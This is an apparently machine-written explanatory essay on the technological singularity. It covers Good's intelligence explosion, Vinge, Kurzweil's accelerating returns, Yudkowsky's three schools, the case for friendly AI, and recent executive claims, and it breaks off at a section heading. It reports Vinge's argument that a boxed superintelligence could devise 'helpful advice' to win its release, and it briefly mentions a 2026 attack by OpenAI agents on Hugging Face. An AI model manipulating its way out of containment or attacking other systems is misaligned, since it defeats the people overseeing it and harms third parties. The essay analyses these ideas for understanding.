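# The Technological Singularity and the Case for Friendly AI

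## What the singularity idea says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or perhaps a period of years, at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change beyond human control or foresight. In the best-known version, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) that does intellectual work better than they do. Since designing machines is intellectual work, the AI can design a better one, which then designs a better one still. If this cycle continues quickly, human minds soon stop being the most capable, and nobody living beforehand can reliably predict what happens next. Writers on the subject have named both immortality and human extinction as possible outcomes.

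The worry that machines will overtake people is older than the term "singularity". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, the British computing pioneer, who thought in 1951 that machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had begun to think, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war gave the idea its present form.

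### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good developed his argument about ultraintelligent machines from talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished the text in May 1964, according to his note on the paper, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

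Much of Good's argument rests on his definition. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual activity must also beat everyone at machine design, because Good counts machine design as an intellectual activity. Gizmodo was therefore too generous in calling the argument "a simple and elegant proof". The definition doesn't establish whether anyone can build such a machine, or whether its successors would keep finding large improvements. Good also doesn't say how long each round of improvement would take, so although "explosion" suggests something fast, the rounds could take days or decades.

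The condition about docility deserves more attention than it usually gets. In Good's account, people learn how to control the machine by asking it. Control therefore depends on the machine already being cooperative, and Good does not suggest in the passage where that cooperativeness would come from. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, an online collection of lines from the paper, ends the famous sentence just before the condition, which makes the promise appear unconditional.

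Good had already described the explosion in a 1959 lecture, where he said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Muehlhauser lists the lecture as an early statement of the need for human-friendly goals. Good (1962) also noticed a gap in the reasoning, since a selfish machine might not want to design a much better machine to replace itself. He proposed letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He also thought there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

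Good still supported building such a machine. His 1965 paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and much of the rest is about the brain and how a machine might represent and recall meaning. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He declined to guess what principles later machines would follow, because ultraintelligent machines would be designing them. He thought it more probable than not that all this would happen within the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his guess about neural circuitry has held up better, since today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

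### How the word "singularity" came into it

The word "singularity" has a separate history, which begins with an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped design the first electronic computers and died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), a fellow mathematician and friend of twenty-five years, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Both men would have recognised the play on the mathematical term, which means a point near which a function never settles towards any value, finite or infinite.

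Later writers have relied heavily on this one sentence. Ulam was reporting a conversation from memory and did not put the words in quotation marks, so the phrase could be von Neumann's or his own. The sentence immediately follows a remark by von Neumann that future generations might lose interest in abstract science, and it contains nothing about intelligent machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a 2001 interview reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he dated his first use of "technological singularity" to a 1982 panel discussion. His piece of about 900 words in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* was, as he puts it in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his "first in-print fling at the Singularity".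 In it he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also complained that novelists could no longer extrapolate honestly to a future among the stars. Anyone setting a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

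Ten years later he made the case at length at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) opens with the forecast that "within thirty years" people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same thirty-year forecast for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. About four years of that period remain.

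Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged that it could fail. If single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, he wrote, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it, and the singularity would never happen.

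Vinge also described four possible routes to the singularity: AI, large computer networks that "wake up", links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. All four lead to a mind greater than the human one, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress going very fast, which on its own would produce only a glut of technical riches.

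The word then spread through science fiction, where it drew some mockery. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* quotes a line from a 1994 issue of the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* that treats enthusiasm for the Singularity as an illness. Its sufferers say it is pointless to work in doomed industries such as microelectronics.

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought the idea to a much larger audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He defines the singularity there as a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed" (The Kurzweil Library, *Singularity is Near Chapter 1*). This definition does not mention superhuman intelligence, which Vinge had treated as essential, though the book discusses it throughout. Kurzweil set the date at 2045 by extrapolating from the premise, summarized in MIT Libraries' notice of the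 book, *Year 145* (2011), that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate.

### How the terms fit together

Writers use several of these terms loosely, sometimes as synonyms. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for instance, introduce "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. It helps to distinguish the terms, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) do in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, where recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process and the singularity is the end state. Superintelligence can be added as what the process produces.

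*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, improved enormously at chess and Go by playing against itself, but it did not get better at making game-playing programs. As Klainerman (2026) points out in *Will AI kill us all*, it learned inside a framework that people had designed and that stayed fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental coding system, comes closer to recursive self-improvement. It changes its own software and tests each change on programming problems, and some of the changes also make it better at producing later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, coined the name *seed AI* for a system designed from the outset to improve itself in this way from a modest beginning.

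An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough to raise capability very fast and far past the human level. If each round of improvement brings a smaller gain than the last, or takes longer, AI systems could keep improving their successors for years without an explosion. So a laboratory that shows its models helping to build the next models has shown that recursive self-improvement exists, but the size and timing of the gains still have to be measured.

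*Superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains of interest. Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is like a human one but runs much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" mind, which also differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time. It is doubtful that this would produce any human insight. He thought most speculation assumed the weak kind. Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion, since people might reach it slowly through their own research or by altering their own brains.

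The *singularity* is the result that people hope for or fear, a world in which superintelligence drives events. The term describes the state of that world and what humans can still foresee or control, not only what machines can do.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge called the transition soft if it takes years, in which case people may still be arguing about when it began and ended, and hard if it takes a very short time. He counted Kurzweil among the soft-takeoff writers. In current usage, "hard" means something like hours to weeks. The difference matters because people can notice and correct mistakes during a soft takeoff, while they can still control the systems, but may have to get things right before a hard one begins.

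### The question Good left open

Vinge admired Good's argument but thought Good had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He considered two ways of keeping such a machine under control and rejected both. One was to lock it up and use only its answers. Vinge asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. The other was to build strict rules into the machine's mind. Vinge expected that rules strict enough for safety would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, so competition would favour the rival. For the same reason, he doubted that laws against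 building such machines would work, since they would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute, the small research organisation he helped to found, gave a different answer, which they called *friendly AI*. It means AI whose goals benefit people and stay that way as the system grows more capable; the "friendly" refers to goals and results, and a system with charming manners could fail the test completely. The hope was that a machine with the right goals would need no cage, because it would not want to do the things the cage was there to prevent. (The later and wider term for work on making AI systems pursue what people intend is *alignment*.)

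For decades, mostly futurists, novelists and a few academics discussed the singularity. Companies and governments are now concerned with it too, mainly because firms are trying to build the mechanism behind it. Zhang and colleagues describe the large AI laboratories as investing heavily in systems that refine their own methods and even their own parameters, although they judge that most such loops still level off quickly. Executives have also adopted the vocabulary. Klainerman, a mathematician, notes that Elon Musk said in February 2025 that humanity was on the "event horizon" of the singularity, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said four months later that humanity had passed it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence at the risk of human extinction. His posts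 drew more than 170 million views within days, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models, and politicians began to discuss aggressive federal oversight. Klainerman considers the alarm unfounded because he thinks present systems improve particular components under human direction and are far from a self-sustaining acceleration. Legislators now have to decide how much to restrict the industry while people who know the technology well disagree about whether Good's loop has started.

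## The different meanings of singularity

People who disagree about whether the singularity has begun often mean different things by the word. Some mean that technology in general keeps speeding up, some that machines will soon think in ways nobody can follow, and others that Good's loop of machines designing better machines is already running. Any of these could happen without the others, so evidence for one may not be evidence for the rest.

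### Three schools of thought

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the discussion into three schools, which he called accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each, he distinguished a fairly modest core claim from a much stronger one.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technological change speeds up because technology helps to produce further technology. Change is faster today than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago. On this view, most people underestimate future change because they expect only about as much as they have already seen in their lifetimes. The school's strong claim adds that the acceleration follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

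The event horizon school is named after the boundary around a black hole from inside which light cannot escape. Yudkowsky names Vinge as its advocate. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ from the past in kind, not just in having better gadgets. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as intelligent.

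The intelligence explosion school goes back to Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. Its core claim extends Good's loop to any technology that makes minds smarter, including brain-computer interfaces. The strong version of the claim, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear chain reaction, is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were 0.9, a single improvement would lead to about ten in all, counting itself, and then the process would die out. If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until something stops it. Yudkowsky expects progress to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons and to produce superintelligence before it meets any physical limit, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

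The core claims are compatible. Accelerating technology would bring smarter-than-human minds sooner. If those minds then improved themselves, technology would accelerate further, and the world they made would become harder to imagine.

The strong claims contradict each other. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who describes the world of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do. It also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because faster minds would have outpaced the old curve. The event horizon and explosion claims conflict with each other too, although Yudkowsky does not spell this out. The explosion claim predicts that superintelligent machines will keep improving until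 they reach physical limits, which is the kind of prediction the event horizon claim rules out.

A reply in defense of smooth curves appears in an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on a list run for the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. Damien Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and probably could not have designed current chips without their predecessors. The historical curve therefore included a lot of machine help, and he saw no reason why more of it should turn exponential growth into an explosion. Whether he was right depends on which steps are slowest. If human thought is the slowest step, replacing the human engineer changes the curve, however much design software the engineer had been using. If the slowest steps are building factories and waiting for experiments, the curve could continue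 as before.

Yudkowsky found it "very annoying" when people mashed the schools together into what he called "Singularity paste". His distinction is useful because someone can accept all three core claims and still reject Kurzweil's date of 2045, an intelligence explosion within days, and the idea that the future is unknowable.

### Meanings outside the three schools

Yudkowsky rejected two other uses of the word. The Extropians' FAQ used to define the singularity as an inflection point, the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. He objected that this definition had no premises and no conclusion about why the moment would matter. He was harsher about "apocalyptism", the idea that a group of nerds expects something huge and unspecified to happen, and that this is a religion for geeks. He thought people invented this idea after reading a blog post about a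 newspaper article. The comparison with religion may help explain why the singularity attracts people, but it doesn't affect whether a machine can design a better machine.

The inflection point deserves more credit than Yudkowsky gave it. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) describes a model that supplies the missing premises. It assumes that the universe contains a finite amount of useful knowledge, *K*, and that new facts become harder to find as people use up the supply. If *X* is the knowledge they have so far and *r* is a constant, knowledge grows at the rate *r*(*K* − *X*)*X*. Growth is almost exponential while *X* is small, then fades as *K* − *X* shrinks towards zero. The rate is highest when *X* is half of *K*, so people living at this inflection point would have seen only acceleration and would be badly wrong to expect more. On a historical scale,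 the whole passage from a pre-technological society to a maximally advanced one would be very brief. However, nobody knows *K*, and well before the midpoint the curve looks much like one that never levels off.

Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature. They include accelerating change and the prediction horizon, which is his name for Yudkowsky's event horizon. He lists the intelligence explosion separately from the emergence of superintelligence. He also lists self-improving technology, a broader version of the intelligence explosion in which better tools of any kind speed up the making of better tools.

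The list also includes the inflection point and three meanings that have little to do with Yudkowsky's schools. A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, like the evolution of multicellular animals from single cells. For humanity, it could mean merging into a kind of super-organism or giving way to artificial successors. In a complexity disaster, growing interconnection brings growing benefits but also makes society less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. Infinite progress means that some quantity becomes infinite within a finite time. Sandberg says that few people, if any, think this plausible, and he complains that critics, misled by the word "singularity", assume that every version involves such an infinity and dismiss them all as unphysical.

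He agrees that the largest groupings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, and he credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing them in 1998. But he adds two questions that apply to nearly all nine meanings. One is whether the change is local, in a single machine or small group, or global, across the whole economy. The other is whether it happens on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Two people who both predict an intelligence explosion may therefore be predicting very different things, such as a single machine that rapidly improves itself over a weekend and an economy that transforms over a century.

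*Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2013), a collection of academic essays, instead describes the singularity by its effects, as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", and perhaps human nature, before the middle of this century. This definition leaves the cause open, which suits a book that covers two separate scenarios. In one, software minds improve themselves until they far surpass people. In the other, people use enhancement technologies to become more than human. But the definition is too broad. Read literally, it would include an engineered pandemic that killed most of humanity, which nobody in the debate would call a singularity.

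Some of the book's contributors were much more selective. Muehlhauser and Salamon defend the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but say they do not assume that Moore's law will continue, that hardware determines progress in software, that technological trends are exponential, or even that progress in AI will accelerate. Their argument therefore does without nearly all of the strong version of accelerating change. Bostrom distances himself from the word "singularity" in *Past developments and present capabilities*, the opening chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, where he says that the book is not about the "miscellaneous notions" that people sometimes gather under the name. The entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people interested in friendly AI write, keeps the word but says the site is mostly concerned with the intelligence explosion.

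### Predicting a mind smarter than one's own

Of the three schools, the event horizon matters most for friendly AI, because in its strong form it would make preparation pointless.

In 1993 Vinge returned to his complaint about science fiction, writing that its writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". The argument for this is that people often forecast what others will do by imagining themselves in the same position. This works tolerably well between minds of similar ability, but a forecaster who tries it with a much smarter mind will come up only with ideas he could have had himself.

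A chess example makes the argument more exact. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. A weaker player therefore cannot predict all its moves. This reasoning is sound, but it shows that the future is unpredictable only if nobody can predict a result without first predicting the steps that lead to it.

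Yudkowsky rejects that assumption in Read the Sequences' *Belief in Intelligence*, again using chess. He considers his belief that Kasparov is a better player than some ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He is too weak a player to predict either man's moves. He can only guess the move that looks strongest to him, and in any given position that guess is the same for both men. His belief about Kasparov's ability therefore doesn't change what he expects on the next move, but it does lead him to expect that the game will end in a win for Kasparov. An enormous number of final positions would fit that prediction, but Mr. G could still refute it by winning or drawing.

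His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky cannot predict any of the friend's turns, but he can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport. To do this, he must know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans competently and knows the city. He does not need to know the streets, or even where the journey starts.

In both examples, the prediction depends on knowing the goal. A skilled driver with unknown intentions could end up anywhere, and one who wanted to kidnap the passenger would probably succeed.

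Chess, however, is an unusually favourable case, because the rules define winning and allow only three results. The prediction also relies on Kasparov being stronger than his opponent. If the players were equally good, nobody could predict the winner from their goals, and the same would hold for several superintelligent machines with conflicting goals. Chess also differs from most of life in that only the result matters, so nobody minds which pieces Kasparov sacrifices. A driver who reached the airport on time by driving through a crowd would still have confirmed Yudkowsky's prediction. A forecast from goals is therefore useful to people only if they know whether the goal covers the things they care about, including how the machine gets its result.

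Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, answered a popular version of the thesis, which holds that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects. He wrote that the comparison is poor because insects probably do not understand anything. But they do act on a simple model of their surroundings, and within its limits that model works on people. Butterflies avoid humans because they avoid all large animals, while lice and cockroaches thrive by living with us. By analogy, humans might correctly predict a few simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding them. This refutes absolute unpredictability, but humans might still fail to foresee serious dangers, just as a butterfly cannot foresee that a farmer is about to plough up its meadow.

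Vinge did not hold the absolute version. In the same discussion he claimed only that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years or decades of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He said he liked to speculate about what would come afterwards, though he usually acknowledged first that he had no business doing so. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff in finely distributed computer systems, and the second most likely was no singularity at all, because people might never learn to manage complex software.

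Robin Hanson, an economist who had tried to organise the discussion around Vinge's concept, gave up at this point. He complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge would not defend his views about how soon or how fast. Hanson was right that the version Vinge was willing to defend, though believable, rules out very little. The strong version of the thesis is interesting but hard to believe. It would be useful to know which features of a superintelligent future people can predict, but neither version covers this.

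The difference between the two versions matters to anyone deciding whether to work on an AI's goals. Suppose a laboratory could build either a superintelligent machine that aims at human welfare or one that is indifferent to it. If the future after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable, the laboratory has no reason to expect better results from the machine that aims at human welfare, and any effort spent on goals is wasted. It also has no reason to fear the indifferent machine, since a warning of extinction is itself a prediction. But if outcomes depend even roughly on goals, choosing the goals well may be the most useful thing people can do before the singularity. They can do this without foreseeing what the machine will do, as long as they are right that one goal makes a good outcome more likely than another.

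Yudkowsky's essay leads up to his description of friendly AI as a kind of intelligence about which he hopes to gain especially precise abstract knowledge, enough to know the consequence of its actions without knowing the actions themselves. Vinge also wrote in 1993 that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". That freedom would be useless if initial conditions made no foreseeable difference. Vinge added that the right nudge might not be clear. The chess argument does not help identify that nudge, nor does it show that engineers can give a machine the goal they have chosen.

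### Four imagined histories

It is easier to see how the definitions differ by trying them on cases where they disagree. Four imagined histories do this fairly well:

- **Plateau.** Human researchers build a superintelligent machine by ordinary research, and then progress stops. Neither the machine nor anyone else finds a way to improve on existing technology.
- **Boom.** Machines that match people but never exceed them spread through the economy. Growth rises tenfold, say from 3 to 30 per cent a year, so output doubles in under three years instead of about twenty-three.
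- **Slow rise.** AI improves by steady steps and becomes superintelligent over forty years.
- **Software explosion.** AI systems make their successors so much more efficient that within months they are far beyond human ability, while factories, farms and power stations carry on much as before.

| Definition | Plateau | Boom | Slow rise | Software explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | No | Yes | Only if technology in general speeds up | In computing only |
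| Event horizon | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No | No | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inflection point | Yes, if progress was fastest just before it stopped | Only if growth later slows | Only if progress later slows | Only if progress later slows |
| Radical change to civilization | Probably | Yes | Yes | Not at first |

Vinge's 1993 essay supports two different answers about the plateau. He first says that superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity, which would make the plateau a clear case. He later treats the "intellectual runaway" as the essence, and the plateau lacks one. The table uses superhumanity as the criterion, because a world with a superintelligent machine could be very hard to foresee even if its technology never changed again.

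An economic boom without smarter-than-human intelligence would easily meet Kurzweil's definition of the singularity, but not Vinge's. Such a boom is plausible, at least in theory. In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) concludes from a range of growth models that extremely rapid growth is likely if "mental capital", the ability embodied in people or AI systems, becomes cheap to copy. This conclusion does not require any of the copies to be smarter than a person.

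Sullivan would have questioned whether the boom lacks superhuman intelligence. He argued in 1998 that companies already make things too complex for any one mind to grasp, such as a Boeing 747, and that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, language, money, writing and law had already brought about the singularity. On that view, a million cooperating machines of human ability would also be superhuman. The argument is hard to fault on its own terms, but it places the singularity so far in the past that the word no longer describes anything new that AI might bring about.

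A slow rise in machine intelligence might seem sudden to people. In a model that Sandberg calls linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly, as *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time. He supposes that the machines' apparent intelligence grows exponentially, as *e*<sup>*a*+*bt*</sup>, because people are much less sensitive to differences among minds far below their own than to differences near the human level. People would notice hardly any progress for a long time, and then machines would seem to race through the human range. People could then sincerely report a sudden singularity even though machine intelligence had grown at a constant rate.

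People might instead keep adjusting and never feel that they had reached a singularity. Mike Lorrey suggested in the 1998 discussion that people's ability to see ahead would grow along with their intelligence, so the singularity would always be in the future, like a horizon. Vinge accepted this for people who had become more than human. He still preferred the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, to a human. He compared it to an embryo growing into a child. The child may include the embryo, but it would be odd to describe the change as the embryo seeing further. People who stayed as they were would not gain this ability to see further ahead.

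A forty-year rise that began now would also end in the 2060s, too late to meet the deadline in *Singularity Hypotheses*. That seems a good reason to put dates in forecasts rather than definitions.

The software explosion is a singularity in Sandberg's local sense but hardly one in his global sense. Finney and Hanson disagreed about a similar case. Finney imagined laboratories producing new ideas far faster than society could take them up, and doubted that economic growth would then be the right measure of progress. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could use, and that the rate at which people absorb change had long limited growth. The software explosion might not show up in economic output for years. It could still be the most dangerous of the four histories, because a small group, or the machines themselves, could gain an enormous advantage while most people's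 daily lives changed too little for them to notice.

The event horizon and the emergence of superintelligence have the same entries throughout the table, so these histories don't distinguish the two meanings. They differ if the chess reply is correct, because three of the histories would then contain a superintelligence but none would contain an absolutely unpredictable future.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

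In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that humanity had passed the event horizon and that "the takeoff has started". Klainerman takes this event horizon to be a point of no return, whereas Vinge and Yudkowsky used the image for a limit on what people can foresee. A black hole's horizon has both properties, since nobody outside can see past it and nothing inside can get back out. Technological change could have only one of them. People might still be able to stop a development when they can't foresee where it leads, or they might foresee the outcome clearly and have no way to prevent it.

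Altman's claim makes the most sense under a mild definition of the singularity, either the core claim of accelerating change or a slow, ongoing emergence of superintelligence. He cannot mean that superintelligence is already here, because a takeoff that has only started has not yet produced its result. He also cannot hold the strong event horizon thesis, because by calling the coming change gentle he claims to know something about it.

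By the summer of 2026 such claims had become bolder. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reported that Altman now believed humanity had reached the singularity, which it defined as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. That definition requires recursive self-improvement that has already outpaced human understanding, which is much more than a gentle acceleration. Elon Musk had made a similar announcement a few weeks earlier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said more cautiously in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity and conscious AI as speculative and "made up".

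Bostrom suggested that people might not notice when the singularity begins, just as someone falling into a black hole can cross the event horizon while everything still looks the same. The comparison may be right, but it gives little support to claims that the singularity has begun, because a change that people can't notice would be hard to prove. Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement in current AI but also a serious gap, since the systems do not keep learning from experience. He compared using one to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job.

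In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complains that none of the executives has defined the term. He tries several definitions and finds that none has been met. Humans have not merged with AI through brain implants, as Kurzweil expects they will. People can still predict some way into the future. Of ten tasks that Marcus thinks a system as good as the best humans should manage, he counts at most two that current AI can do, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to be far more capable than the best humans.

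Marcus is less convincing on human control. He argues that people could still switch the systems off. He also argues that the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was not a loss of control, because a human at OpenAI launched the exercise without the usual safeguards. But a person can start an exercise without controlling what happens in it, and Marcus concedes that some AI is poorly controlled. His argument does show that the incident was not a runaway on the scale that "singularity" usually implies.

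Musk made his plainest claim in November 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, is one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Two days later, Musk commented under a post about the announcement. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) quotes him as writing "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". He did not say which model he meant or give specific evidence.

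Yann LeCun, formerly the chief AI scientist at Meta, answered within hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces his post. LeCun wrote that there was still no "level-5" autonomous driving, meaning a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours and companies have billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot could come close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

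Musk needs a definition on which the arrival of superintelligence is itself the singularity, whether or not progress then speeds up. He also needs a low standard for superintelligence. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be an extraordinary achievement, but it is one result in one field, and Alpöge presented it as joint work. If outdoing people in a single field were enough, Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 would already have been the singularity.

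LeCun's argument depends on defining superintelligence as covering nearly all domains, including physical skills. That is close to the usual definition, and by that standard his examples are a fair answer to Musk. Some people replied that a 17-year-old has already had seventeen years of training, and that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers. These replies weaken the driving example but don't show that current AI is superhuman in nearly all domains.

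His examples are much weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion. Good's argument is about intellectual activities, especially designing machines. A system that could not drive a car or clear a table might still be better than any human at designing its successor. The result could resemble the software explosion, with physical skills lagging far behind. Finding out whether that has begun would require measuring how much AI is speeding up AI research, which can't be determined from a mathematical proof or the absence of robot cars.

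## The argument from accelerating technological change

The accelerating change school is the only one of the three that claims to forecast dates. Kurzweil, whose forecasts are the best known, predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He gets these dates by measuring how fast technology has improved so far and extending the curve, not from Good's argument about machines designing machines.

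### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The school's core claim involves a feedback loop in which technology helps produce more technology. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, extends this feedback to every evolutionary process, including biological evolution. In a second feedback loop, people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and it then improves faster.

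Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from electromechanical census machines to the personal computers of about 2000. For each machine he plots how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The vertical scale is logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line, but the points curve upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

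Moore's law covers only the last part of this chart. The earlier machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil thinks each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. When one levels off, another takes over, and the joined S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

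The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. This gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *N* × *V*, then the growth is doubly exponential, which means that the logarithm of *V* itself grows exponentially. (Kurzweil slips in the algebra, and the general formula he prints grows more slowly than that, but his assumptions do lead to a double exponential.) The curve he fits to the machines is

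log<sub>10</sub> *V* = 6 × 3.4<sup>(year − 1900)/100</sup> − 11

which gives about 10<sup>9.4</sup> calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and 10<sup>16</sup> in 2023.

A doubly exponential quantity doubles faster and faster but is always finite. Kurzweil's singularity is therefore not a mathematical singularity, as he acknowledges. He says that growth rates stay finite and that the change only looks like a rupture to people with unenhanced minds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) cites a 2003 exchange in which Kurzweil preferred a doubly exponential equation to those that reach infinity, because he found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

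Kurzweil's curve has no date on which progress becomes infinite, a point critics sometimes miss. In *Appendix L*, Bess takes Kurzweil to mean that one doubling of progress will take fourteen years, the next seven, the next three and a half, and so on. By the fifteenth, about 27 years on, a doubling takes eight hours, which Bess calls absurd. Because these halving times add up to 28 years, progress on Bess's reading would become infinite on a fixed date. In his 2001 essay, however, Kurzweil has the rate of progress doubling roughly once a decade. At that pace, successive blocks of progress, each worth twenty years at the starting rate, would take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth would still take nearly a year and would end 44 years after the start. Kurzweil's own figures would be shorter, because he also expects the doubling to quicken somewhat.

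### How he reaches 2029 and 2045

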